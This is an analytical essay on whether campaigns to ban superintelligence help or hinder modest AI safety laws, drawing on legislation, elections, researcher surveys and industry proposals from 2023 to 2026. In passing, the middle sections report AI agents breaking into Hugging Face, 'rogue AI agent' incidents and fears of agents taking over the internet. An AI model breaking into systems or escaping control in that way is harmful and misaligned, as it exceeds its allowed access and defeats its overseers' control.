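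Ball was more flexible. After the veto, he proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules, and expected serious work on any one of them to produce something sensible. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* he also worried that the movement would ally with unions and others who simply dislike AI. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely, who supported the bill, accused its opponents of spreading falsehoods but made an exception for Ball.

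Ban advocacy is therefore most likely to matter to critics like Ball, who might accept a narrow rule but pay attention to who is asking for it. It should matter much less to investors who reject liability altogether. California enacted a narrower transparency law, SB 53, the following year, which suggests changing a bill's contents can help even when its supporters are still seen as doomers.

After the veto of SB 1047, some of the bill's supporters warned the industry that it had rejected the best deal it would ever get and that "anti-tech socialists" would design the next one, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. They were trying to use the threat of a radical flank as leverage after the moderates had lost. Sanders' ban bill two years later looks like the kind of proposal they had in mind, though nothing suggests that the veto caused it.

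### The campaign against Alex Bores

Opponents can also target a bill's sponsor. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer reports that its stated purpose was to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who were not.

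Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* describes a poll from a group supporting Bores that put him at 20%, one point ahead of his rival Micah Lasher. By then, the network had spent $1.95 million on ads against Bores. Spending against him later passed $7 million, according to Newsday (2026), and eventually reached about $8 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favoring AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to help him.

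Lasher won on June 23, 2026, with 39% of the vote. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. A moratorium is more drastic than anything in the RAISE Act, yet most of the AI money was not directed at him. If Leading the Future had chosen targets by how radical their demands were, it should have been at least as worried about Lasher as about Bores.

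Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, gave Rogelberg a simpler explanation. He said Leading the Future wanted to show politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Bores had warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers. A legislator who drew this lesson would avoid sponsoring even a modest AI bill, and keeping away from ban advocates would not protect them.

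Neither Rogelberg nor Axios reports that the ads linked Bores to a pause or a ban. Leading the Future publicly presented itself as a supporter of moderate regulation. After Bores's defeat, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who favor a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

It is unclear whether the money defeated Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin is on Bores' side of the issue, but Lasher had other advantages too. He was the favorite and had $10 million in help from a super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. After winning, Lasher pledged to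 pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had a similar experience, though no ban campaign was involved. In early 2026 the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill as part of its effort against state regulation, even though the bill was about as modest as AI legislation gets and he belonged to the president's party. He refused, criticized the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, and won his race in June.

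### A ban bill as a target

The Sanders-Casar bill gave opponents an actual ban to criticize. In Reason on November 19, 2026, Del Schlangen focused on its "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. He argued that existing models already have one of these traits, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. As evidence, he cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. He wrote that people might disagree about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the bill also covers any system that can automate it.

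Schlangen also raised this objection to Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to his broader bill. Schlangen noted that the broader bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A Republican who liked the narrow idea would now have to ask whether it included the broad bill's language. Casar could avoid this problem by writing a separate definition.

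Loose definitions are a smaller problem for supporters of audit laws than for supporters of bans. A company covered by mistake pays for an unnecessary inspection under an audit law, but under a ban it has to stop work and its executives could go to prison. But when modest bills and bans share technical features, criticism of one can carry over to the other. After the SB 1047 veto, Leicht predicted that thresholds based on computing power would be "politically damaged goods". Sanders and Casar later chose such a threshold for their pause, so the defeat of a modest bill may have hurt a ban.

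### The threat against OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Transformer reported within days, while details were still emerging, that Stop AI and PauseAI had condemned the alleged threat.

Opponents of AI regulation could easily use an incident like this. It fits Leicht's warning two months earlier about association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Transformer's report doesn't describe anyone using the threat against a particular bill, but it was published too soon to cover much of the reaction.

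Even if opponents used the lockdown later, they would be exploiting an alleged threat of violence, which is separate from the demand to stop superintelligence. PauseAI makes a similarly drastic demand but forbids its members to break the law. That rule gives it a good answer when somebody brings up the lockdown, at least with listeners who know that PauseAI and Stop AI are different groups.

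## What ban advocacy does to safety researchers' standing in machine learning

British politicians wanted to know which scientists agreed with ControlAI before they believed it. If campaigning for a ban loses scientists' support, politicians will find every later warning less convincing, including warnings in support of an audit law. Claim (b), that ban advocacy lowers researchers' trust, therefore matters well outside universities. The researchers whose trust matters most work in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI. Safety researchers need these colleagues to hire them, work with them and take their results seriously.

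### What researchers believe

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The table shows how many agreed with five statements, and each profession's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

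| Statement | Agree | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
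| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Industry respondents were the most inclined to think people overstate the risks, but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Researchers can evidently value safety work without sharing the fears that lead some colleagues to demand a ban.

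The sample is weak because nine in ten people didn't answer the email, and those who did may care more about safety than the rest. The breakdown by profession is even weaker because the groups seem to be small. The published percentages fit a total of 86 people who gave their profession, with 14 in industry and 8 in safety. Field reports that 36% of the industry group wanted to develop AGI rapidly, which would be five people.

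Asked when to build AGI, the safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" over "never". That answer fits a pause or a conditional ban but not the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill, so the bill may go too far even for many people in AI safety.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers a more direct question for a report it published in March 2025. Most either opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control it or thought a halt couldn't be enforced, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). A smaller group supported a halt. The conditional ban that 64% of American adults accepted in the Future of Life Institute's poll therefore seems to be a minority position among researchers, or at least it was before the AI incidents of 2026.

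Both surveys measured beliefs, which are a poor guide to whom researchers respect, just as they are with voters. A professor may agree that safety matters and still decide not to hire a postdoc who pickets OpenAI. Measuring standing would require asking researchers what they think of ban advocates and their work, ideally before and after a campaign.

### A field wary of forecasts

AI researchers had reasons to distrust dramatic predictions long before anyone asked for a ban. AAAI (2025) describes how the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and how other computer scientists became skeptical of it. Many machine learning researchers avoided even the term "artificial intelligence". They learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

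A call to ban superintelligence goes against this habit because it depends on a prediction about machines that nobody has built. A warning about extinction that proposes no policy depends on the same kind of prediction. A safety researcher who stops calling for a ban but keeps making the prediction may therefore recover little of the respect they lost.

The habit has weakened, though. AAAI notes that many leading academics broke with it by signing the 2023 pause letter, and that language models have made some once-futuristic ideas ordinary. Of the researchers who answered its questions on ethics and safety, 67.5% called the subject relevant or very relevant to their own work. Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about, so this figure overstates interest across the field.

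Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, ignored warnings about AI risk for years. In an open letter to former students and other researchers, he blames motivated reasoning (Bengio 2026). He loved his work, couldn't face the thought that it might do harm, and told himself that others would fix any serious problem in time. ChatGPT's release made this too hard to believe. He doesn't mention being put off by anyone's demands. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a surprising new model can change a senior researcher's mind when years of argument have not.

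### The quarrel over the pause letter

Among researchers, the most public criticism of the 2023 letter came from those in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded within days. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, but they objected that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing. They too wanted regulation, especially rules requiring companies to disclose what data they train on.

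According to AAAI, some ethics researchers also suspected that companies talk up extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to divert attention from present harms. AAAI doubts that a company gains from saying its technology could end humanity.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the main complaint the distraction argument, which holds that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes can't go to helping people whom AI is hurting now. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe did not make the public less concerned about present harms, but a grant committee with a fixed budget may have to choose between funding work on catastrophes and work on present harms.

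Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The separation is not complete, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

The division predates the letter. The distraction argument is an objection to worrying about extinction at all, and the two camps already had different methods and conferences. The letter may have made the division worse, but the collaboration figures combine all six years, so checking this would require separate figures for the years before and after March 2023. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the letter as a sign of what the camps have in common. This fits poorly with the reaction of Gebru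 and her coauthors, though the support and the anger may have come from different people in the field.

Researchers from both camps have also worked together for years against lethal autonomous weapons, a cause whose supporters often call for a ban. Calling for a ban evidently doesn't divide the camps when they agree on the harm. About 56% of the researchers who answered AAAI's questions on the subject wanted the camps to coordinate better.

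### Critics who share the concern

*Don't associate AI safety with activism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against PauseAI from within the movement. Its author agrees with the group's goal and calls its members "good, thoughtful people", but objects that the group copies the look and language of activism, with protests outside offices and slogans in capital letters. The author thinks many people now associate activists with vandalism and dishonesty, so money spent on PauseAI would make the public trust AI safety less.

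The post contains no data, and one reader replied that it was too shallow to change anyone's mind. It is also about tactics and the general public. A second reader, who also worries about AI safety, raised objections more likely to come from a machine learning researcher. This reader shared the familiar worry that chips would keep improving during a pause, and thought a better understanding of how brains learn might make large training runs unnecessary. If researchers lose respect for ban advocates, weak answers to such objections may be a bigger cause than protests. Shlegeris's remark that people at AI companies notice bad arguments is consistent with this.

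Marcus also disagreed with the Sanders-Casar proposal on substance. He thought a permanent, unilateral ban on superhuman AI was too broad and predicted that it would leave the United States behind. He also thought the proposal neglected current risks in favor of hypothetical ones, and quoted the virologist Angela Rasmussen's suggestion that "we should ban banning things based on hypothetical risks". He called the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure an AI system's abilities, and feared that authoritarians could exploit the rules.

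Still, Marcus praised the sponsors for putting a proposal in writing, and recommended that they borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre's text would let companies keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more general and autonomous systems only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems. Marcus preferred this to a ban that only Congress could lift, because it gives companies a standard to meet and a reason to do the research needed to meet it.

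Aguirre helps lead the Future of Life Institute, which organized both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Marcus rejected one ban and, in the same post, took advice from one of the best-known campaigners for another, so his objection to the bill did not lead him to dismiss everyone who wants a prohibition. But Marcus is a longtime critic of the industry and may be more forgiving than a typical machine learning engineer.

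Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are further from the ban advocates' position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They recommend reforming institutions and making society better able to absorb shocks.

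Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the pause letter in 2023 for emphasizing speculative risks. After three years of campaigns for pauses and bans, they still did not support either, but they did engage with the possibility that worries ban advocates most. Their essay is about AI's effects and how to respond to them, so it is only indirect evidence of what they think of the campaigners.

### Researchers who sign

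Some of the most respected people in the field have publicly called for a ban. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, signed the 2025 Statement (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A year later, he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to publicly disclose AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulation*). Hinton's support for a ban did not stop other scientists from joining him in a milder request. Some of the 400 probably agreed with him already, so we can learn little from the letter about researchers who had doubts.

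The employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill took a greater personal risk, because the bill would stop much of their employers' work. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and didn't want anyone to gamble on it. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind considered existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path, and called a ban on developing superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

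Both endorsers evidently expected to be able to say this and keep working, or cared more about saying it than about keeping their jobs. Colleagues who feared for their jobs would have stayed silent, so we can't conclude from the endorsements that signing is safe. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a milder request for an international effort to pace development. An employee can ask for pacing much more easily than for a ban that carries prison sentences.

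On October 8, 2026, Bengio told researchers who truly prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stay. Some had already left, including Benton (2026), who wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to the evaluator METR.

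Bengio's appeal could raise or lower the standing of safety research. People who quit can criticize the companies freely, and outsiders may trust them more. But an OpenAI engineer who never meets safety researchers may come to see them all as opponents, and managers may hesitate to hire applicants who might resign in public. The anonymous lab researcher in the 2023 debate, who thought most of the best safety work happened inside these companies, would regard a mass departure as a serious loss. Two months is too short to tell which effect is larger.

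### Jobs, money, papers and access

Decisions with something at stake, such as whom to fund, are better evidence than opinions. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI. He also addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23, 2026. Governments plainly did not shun him for signing both the pause letter and the Statement. However, they were funding technical research by one of the world's most famous computer scientists, and a junior researcher with the same opinions could not expect the same welcome.

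Published papers are a poor guide to reputation. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, almost as many as the 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety researchers can certainly publish. But reviewers at the main machine learning conferences usually don't see who wrote a paper, so a researcher could lose many colleagues' respect without having any more papers rejected.

There seems to be no systematic evidence on how supporting a ban affects researchers' hiring or their access to companies' models. Nobody appears to have compared the careers of researchers who signed the 2023 letter with those of similar researchers who didn't, or counted how often companies refuse to share models with outsiders who support a ban. Companies rarely explain such refusals. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis,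 who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. His laboratory would have trouble justifying a policy of avoiding researchers who ask for the same thing, but a hiring manager could still pass over such an applicant without giving a reason.

### Signatories and everyone else

Signing a call for a ban can help the signer's reputation and hurt that of safety research, or the reverse. Some colleagues may think Hinton has become eccentric and yet read safety papers for the first time because he takes the danger seriously. Bengio, protected by his Turing Award, may win grants and invitations while a hiring committee mistakes a doctoral student for a campaigner, even though she studies how language models represent facts and has never signed anything.

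Most of the visible evidence concerns famous signatories, who had the most respect to begin with and would be hurt least by losing some. The surveys cover the field more broadly and show that many researchers support safety work after two years of public argument about a pause, but we can't tell from them whether support would have been higher without that argument.

An experiment could measure both effects. Machine learning researchers would read a short profile of a fictional safety researcher who had signed either a call for a ban or a call for audits, chosen at random. They would say whether they would want that person as a colleague, then rate a safety paper by someone who had signed neither. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly larger than the radical flank effects in Simpson and colleagues' studies, would take about 400 people in each group. At Field's response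 rate, this would require emailing about 8,000 researchers, which is feasible because NeurIPS alone has thousands of authors every year.

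## What happened to modest measures after each ban campaign

Officials adopted or proposed modest measures within months of the March 2023 pause letter, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the September 2026 Sanders-Casar announcement.

This fits claim (f), that asking for a ban makes modest measures easier to pass, but the measures may have been coming anyway. Three questions help to tell which is true. Did the decision-makers mention the demand for a ban? Did their proposals become more like it? Did anything else happen that would explain the change equally well? The answers are only clues, because few politicians would admit that a campaign they reject pushed them to act, and some mention a drastic demand only to look reasonable beside it.

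### The pause letter and the Bletchley summit

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, seven months after the pause letter. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the European Union declared that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but neither the order nor the summit halted any AI development.

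Some lawmakers mentioned the letter while asking for less. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament called parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and asked for a global summit. At a Senate hearing in May, Richard Blumenthal opposed a halt because the rest of the world would not wait, but wanted safeguards. In September he and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop advanced AI. Supporters of a ban hope lawmakers will respond with more modest proposals like these, but Congress never passed the licensing plan.

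The British government seems to have responded more to the warning about extinction. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit eight days after experts and company heads published that warning in May 2023, and he quoted it in a speech shortly before the summit. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate. The warning asked for no particular law, so the summit is at least as encouraging for people who want to talk about extinction without demanding a ban as it is for people who demand one.

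The letter's drafters had also asked for modest measures, including tracking large computing clusters and labeling AI-generated content, and Biden's order contained versions of both. But his administration had been working on AI rules before the letter. It published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022 and guidance on managing AI risks in January 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also startled officials, and because GPT-4 and the letter came out at about the same time, the timing of the order doesn't show which of them officials were reacting to.

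Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform did not mention a pause. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It became law on September 29, 2025, 23 days before the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, so the Statement neither helped nor hurt its passage.

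New York's legislature had also passed its RAISE Act before the Statement, in June 2025, so only the governor's decision came later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a clause forbidding companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

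That clause was the closest thing to a prohibition in the bill, and it disappeared within months of the Statement's well-publicized call for prohibition. If the Statement helped the bill's supporters, other pressures outweighed that help. The technology industry had lobbied against the bill, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws the same month. These pressures would also explain the weaker text even if there was no backlash against the Statement. New York still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

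Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit requirement is stricter than a transparency rule, but it doesn't limit what companies can build.

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic supported all three laws, wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, which were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). By then campaigners had published both the pause letter and the Statement. Amodei is one of the industry's most active advocates of regulation, and his account does not suggest that either had made lawmakers willing to accept much more.

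He thought the evidence had changed, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He also thought a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI had made policymakers more open to action. Ban campaigners may have contributed to that.

Amodei's remark is imperfect evidence of what lawmakers would have accepted, because politics was not his only reason for asking for so little. He also thought that strict laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, since nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. And as the head of an AI company, he has little reason to credit people who want to stop its work.

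### A crowded autumn

In 2026, ban demands, milder proposals and alarming events followed each other so closely that it is hard to tell what caused what.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Amodei proposes mandatory testing and a government power to block releases |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 28 | Laboratory employees publish the Pacing the Frontier statement |
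| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei proposes slowing the pace of AI development |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| November 6 | Casar calls for a ban on recursive self-improvement |
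| November 30 | Amodei proposes five principles for legislation |
| December 3 | The White House announces deadlines for the Accord |

Of the 96 days from September 1 to December 5, 81 fell within 30 days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban or unveiled the bill, or after Casar called for the narrower ban. A measure announced on a random day in that period would therefore have had an 84% chance of seeming to follow a demand for a ban.

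The ban and the milder proposals also had a common cause. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026) links the ban to the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, which also alarmed people inside the companies. If a break-in leads one person to demand a ban and another to demand testing, the demands will appear together even if neither person influenced the other.

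The July employee statement shows that the shift began before the Sanders-Casar plan. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) connects the statement to the Hugging Face break-in, which had frightened people in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

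The Trump administration had also begun restricting frontier models before Sanders asked Congress to ban any frontier AI. Nolan reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, and Congress had not passed the testing plan of Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Comparing drafts from before and after September 3 would show whether the senators made their plan stricter or weaker after the ban became public.

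### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's proposals moved closer to what ban advocates want. In June he called for outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block the release of any model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposal as going far beyond anything then under serious discussion in Washington.

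On September 12 he asked for a slower pace of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators the access that employees have, as Anthropic promised to do at once
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

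Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, reports.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

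Amodei mentioned the 2023 call for a pause only to say that it "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, and compared pausing to study them with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had come to accept a central argument for a pause, that safety research needs time to catch up, but he attributed this change to better models rather than to the people who had been making the argument since 2023.

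Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure on Amodei. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, recounts that Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Amodei's essay appeared days after an employee quit over safety. Amodei did not cite the resignation as a reason, but a chief executive might be reluctant to admit that it had pushed him. He could also have planned the essay earlier, since he had signed the employee statement in July.

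By November 30 he wanted most of this written into law. He would require companies to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or start using it internally, and to let evaluators in. Stanton reports that under the proposal, the government could block training as well as releases. A "speed limit" would prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement, and another rule would moderate the industry's pace of progress.

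Amodei's proposal to let the government block training is the closest he comes to a ban. His June plan would have let the government keep a dangerous model off the market, and his November plan would also let it stop a company from building one. A ban on superintelligence would forbid a whole class of systems in advance, whereas under Amodei's plan officials would judge each model separately, and development would continue unless they found an unacceptable risk.

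In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. It had also begun waiting 14 days before letting a new model help improve later ones. The proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

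Demands for a ban may have made it easier for Amodei to propose all this, because he could present himself as wanting to slow down without stopping. But he had already gone well beyond transparency rules in June, before Sanders and Casar announced their plan. The changes since then match the reasons he gave. The Democrats' victory in November also gave him a practical reason to publish principles for legislation, since a Congress more interested in regulating AI would take office in January.

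### The White House Accord

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but on September 29 he signed an agreement with six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

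The Biden administration had done something similar in July 2023, four months after the pause letter, when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Both times, the president got companies to accept some oversight without asking Congress for a law. Such agreements may partly satisfy public demand for action and reduce pressure for binding rules. Casar had already dismissed this approach when he unveiled his bill, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call).

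The Accord's terms are closer to the companies' proposals than to the ban. Two weeks before the signing, Amodei and Altman both offered to let in outside evaluators, and Amodei later said that the Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. Trump still opposed stronger controls. A week before the signing, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Fear of tougher laws could still have encouraged everyone to sign the commitments. The White House was already considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the Sanders-Casar bill had little chance of passing, so companies had more reason to fear milder laws from a future Democratic Congress.

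The promises have since become more definite. On December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The announcement came a month after the Democrats' victory and three days after Amodei's second essay, and either could have made officials act sooner. Officials may also just have been carrying out what the companies promised in September.

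### The narrower ban

By the end of November, Casar and Amodei both wanted the law to prevent AI from improving itself without control. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced a plan to regulate the industry on September 29, and it included a temporary ban on recursive AI (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026).

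This could mean that the broad ban had made a narrow one seem moderate. The dates suggest that an idea from inside the companies may also have helped a ban advocate find a narrower demand. The employees who signed the July statement had singled out automated AI development as what to slow down five weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their plan. Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, only after the election, one day after METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Reason.

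Casar has not replaced his original demand with the narrower one. He and Sanders still wanted their full bill in December. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts thought Amodei's plan would still allow dangerous progress. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar said. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers had responded similarly to Amodei's first essay, demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

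This criticism could make Amodei look moderate to conservatives, but there was little sign of that in its first days. Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

The next Congress will need votes from both progressives and Republicans to pass a pacing law without Trump's support. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate, because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. For each progressive who votes against a pacing law because it is too weak, supporters would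 need one more Republican vote.

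## Lessons from the nuclear freeze and disarmament campaigns

The pause letter is less than four years old, so there has been little time to judge its effect on AI law. People have campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1945, and historians have had decades to study what governments conceded to the campaigners and why. Three of these campaigns asked governments to stop something outright: the movement against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, the American freeze campaign of the 1980s, and the push for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

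The arms controllers were the moderates. They accepted that some countries would keep nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, and wanted agreements to limit their arsenals and make war less likely. Their position resembles that of people who want AI companies audited while development continues.

### The test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. Protest grew over the following years, but the protesters' demands differed. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in the United States in 1957, began by asking for an end to testing.

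President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concludes that protests in the United States and abroad made Eisenhower's administration realize that any talks would have to prioritize ending nuclear tests. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details.

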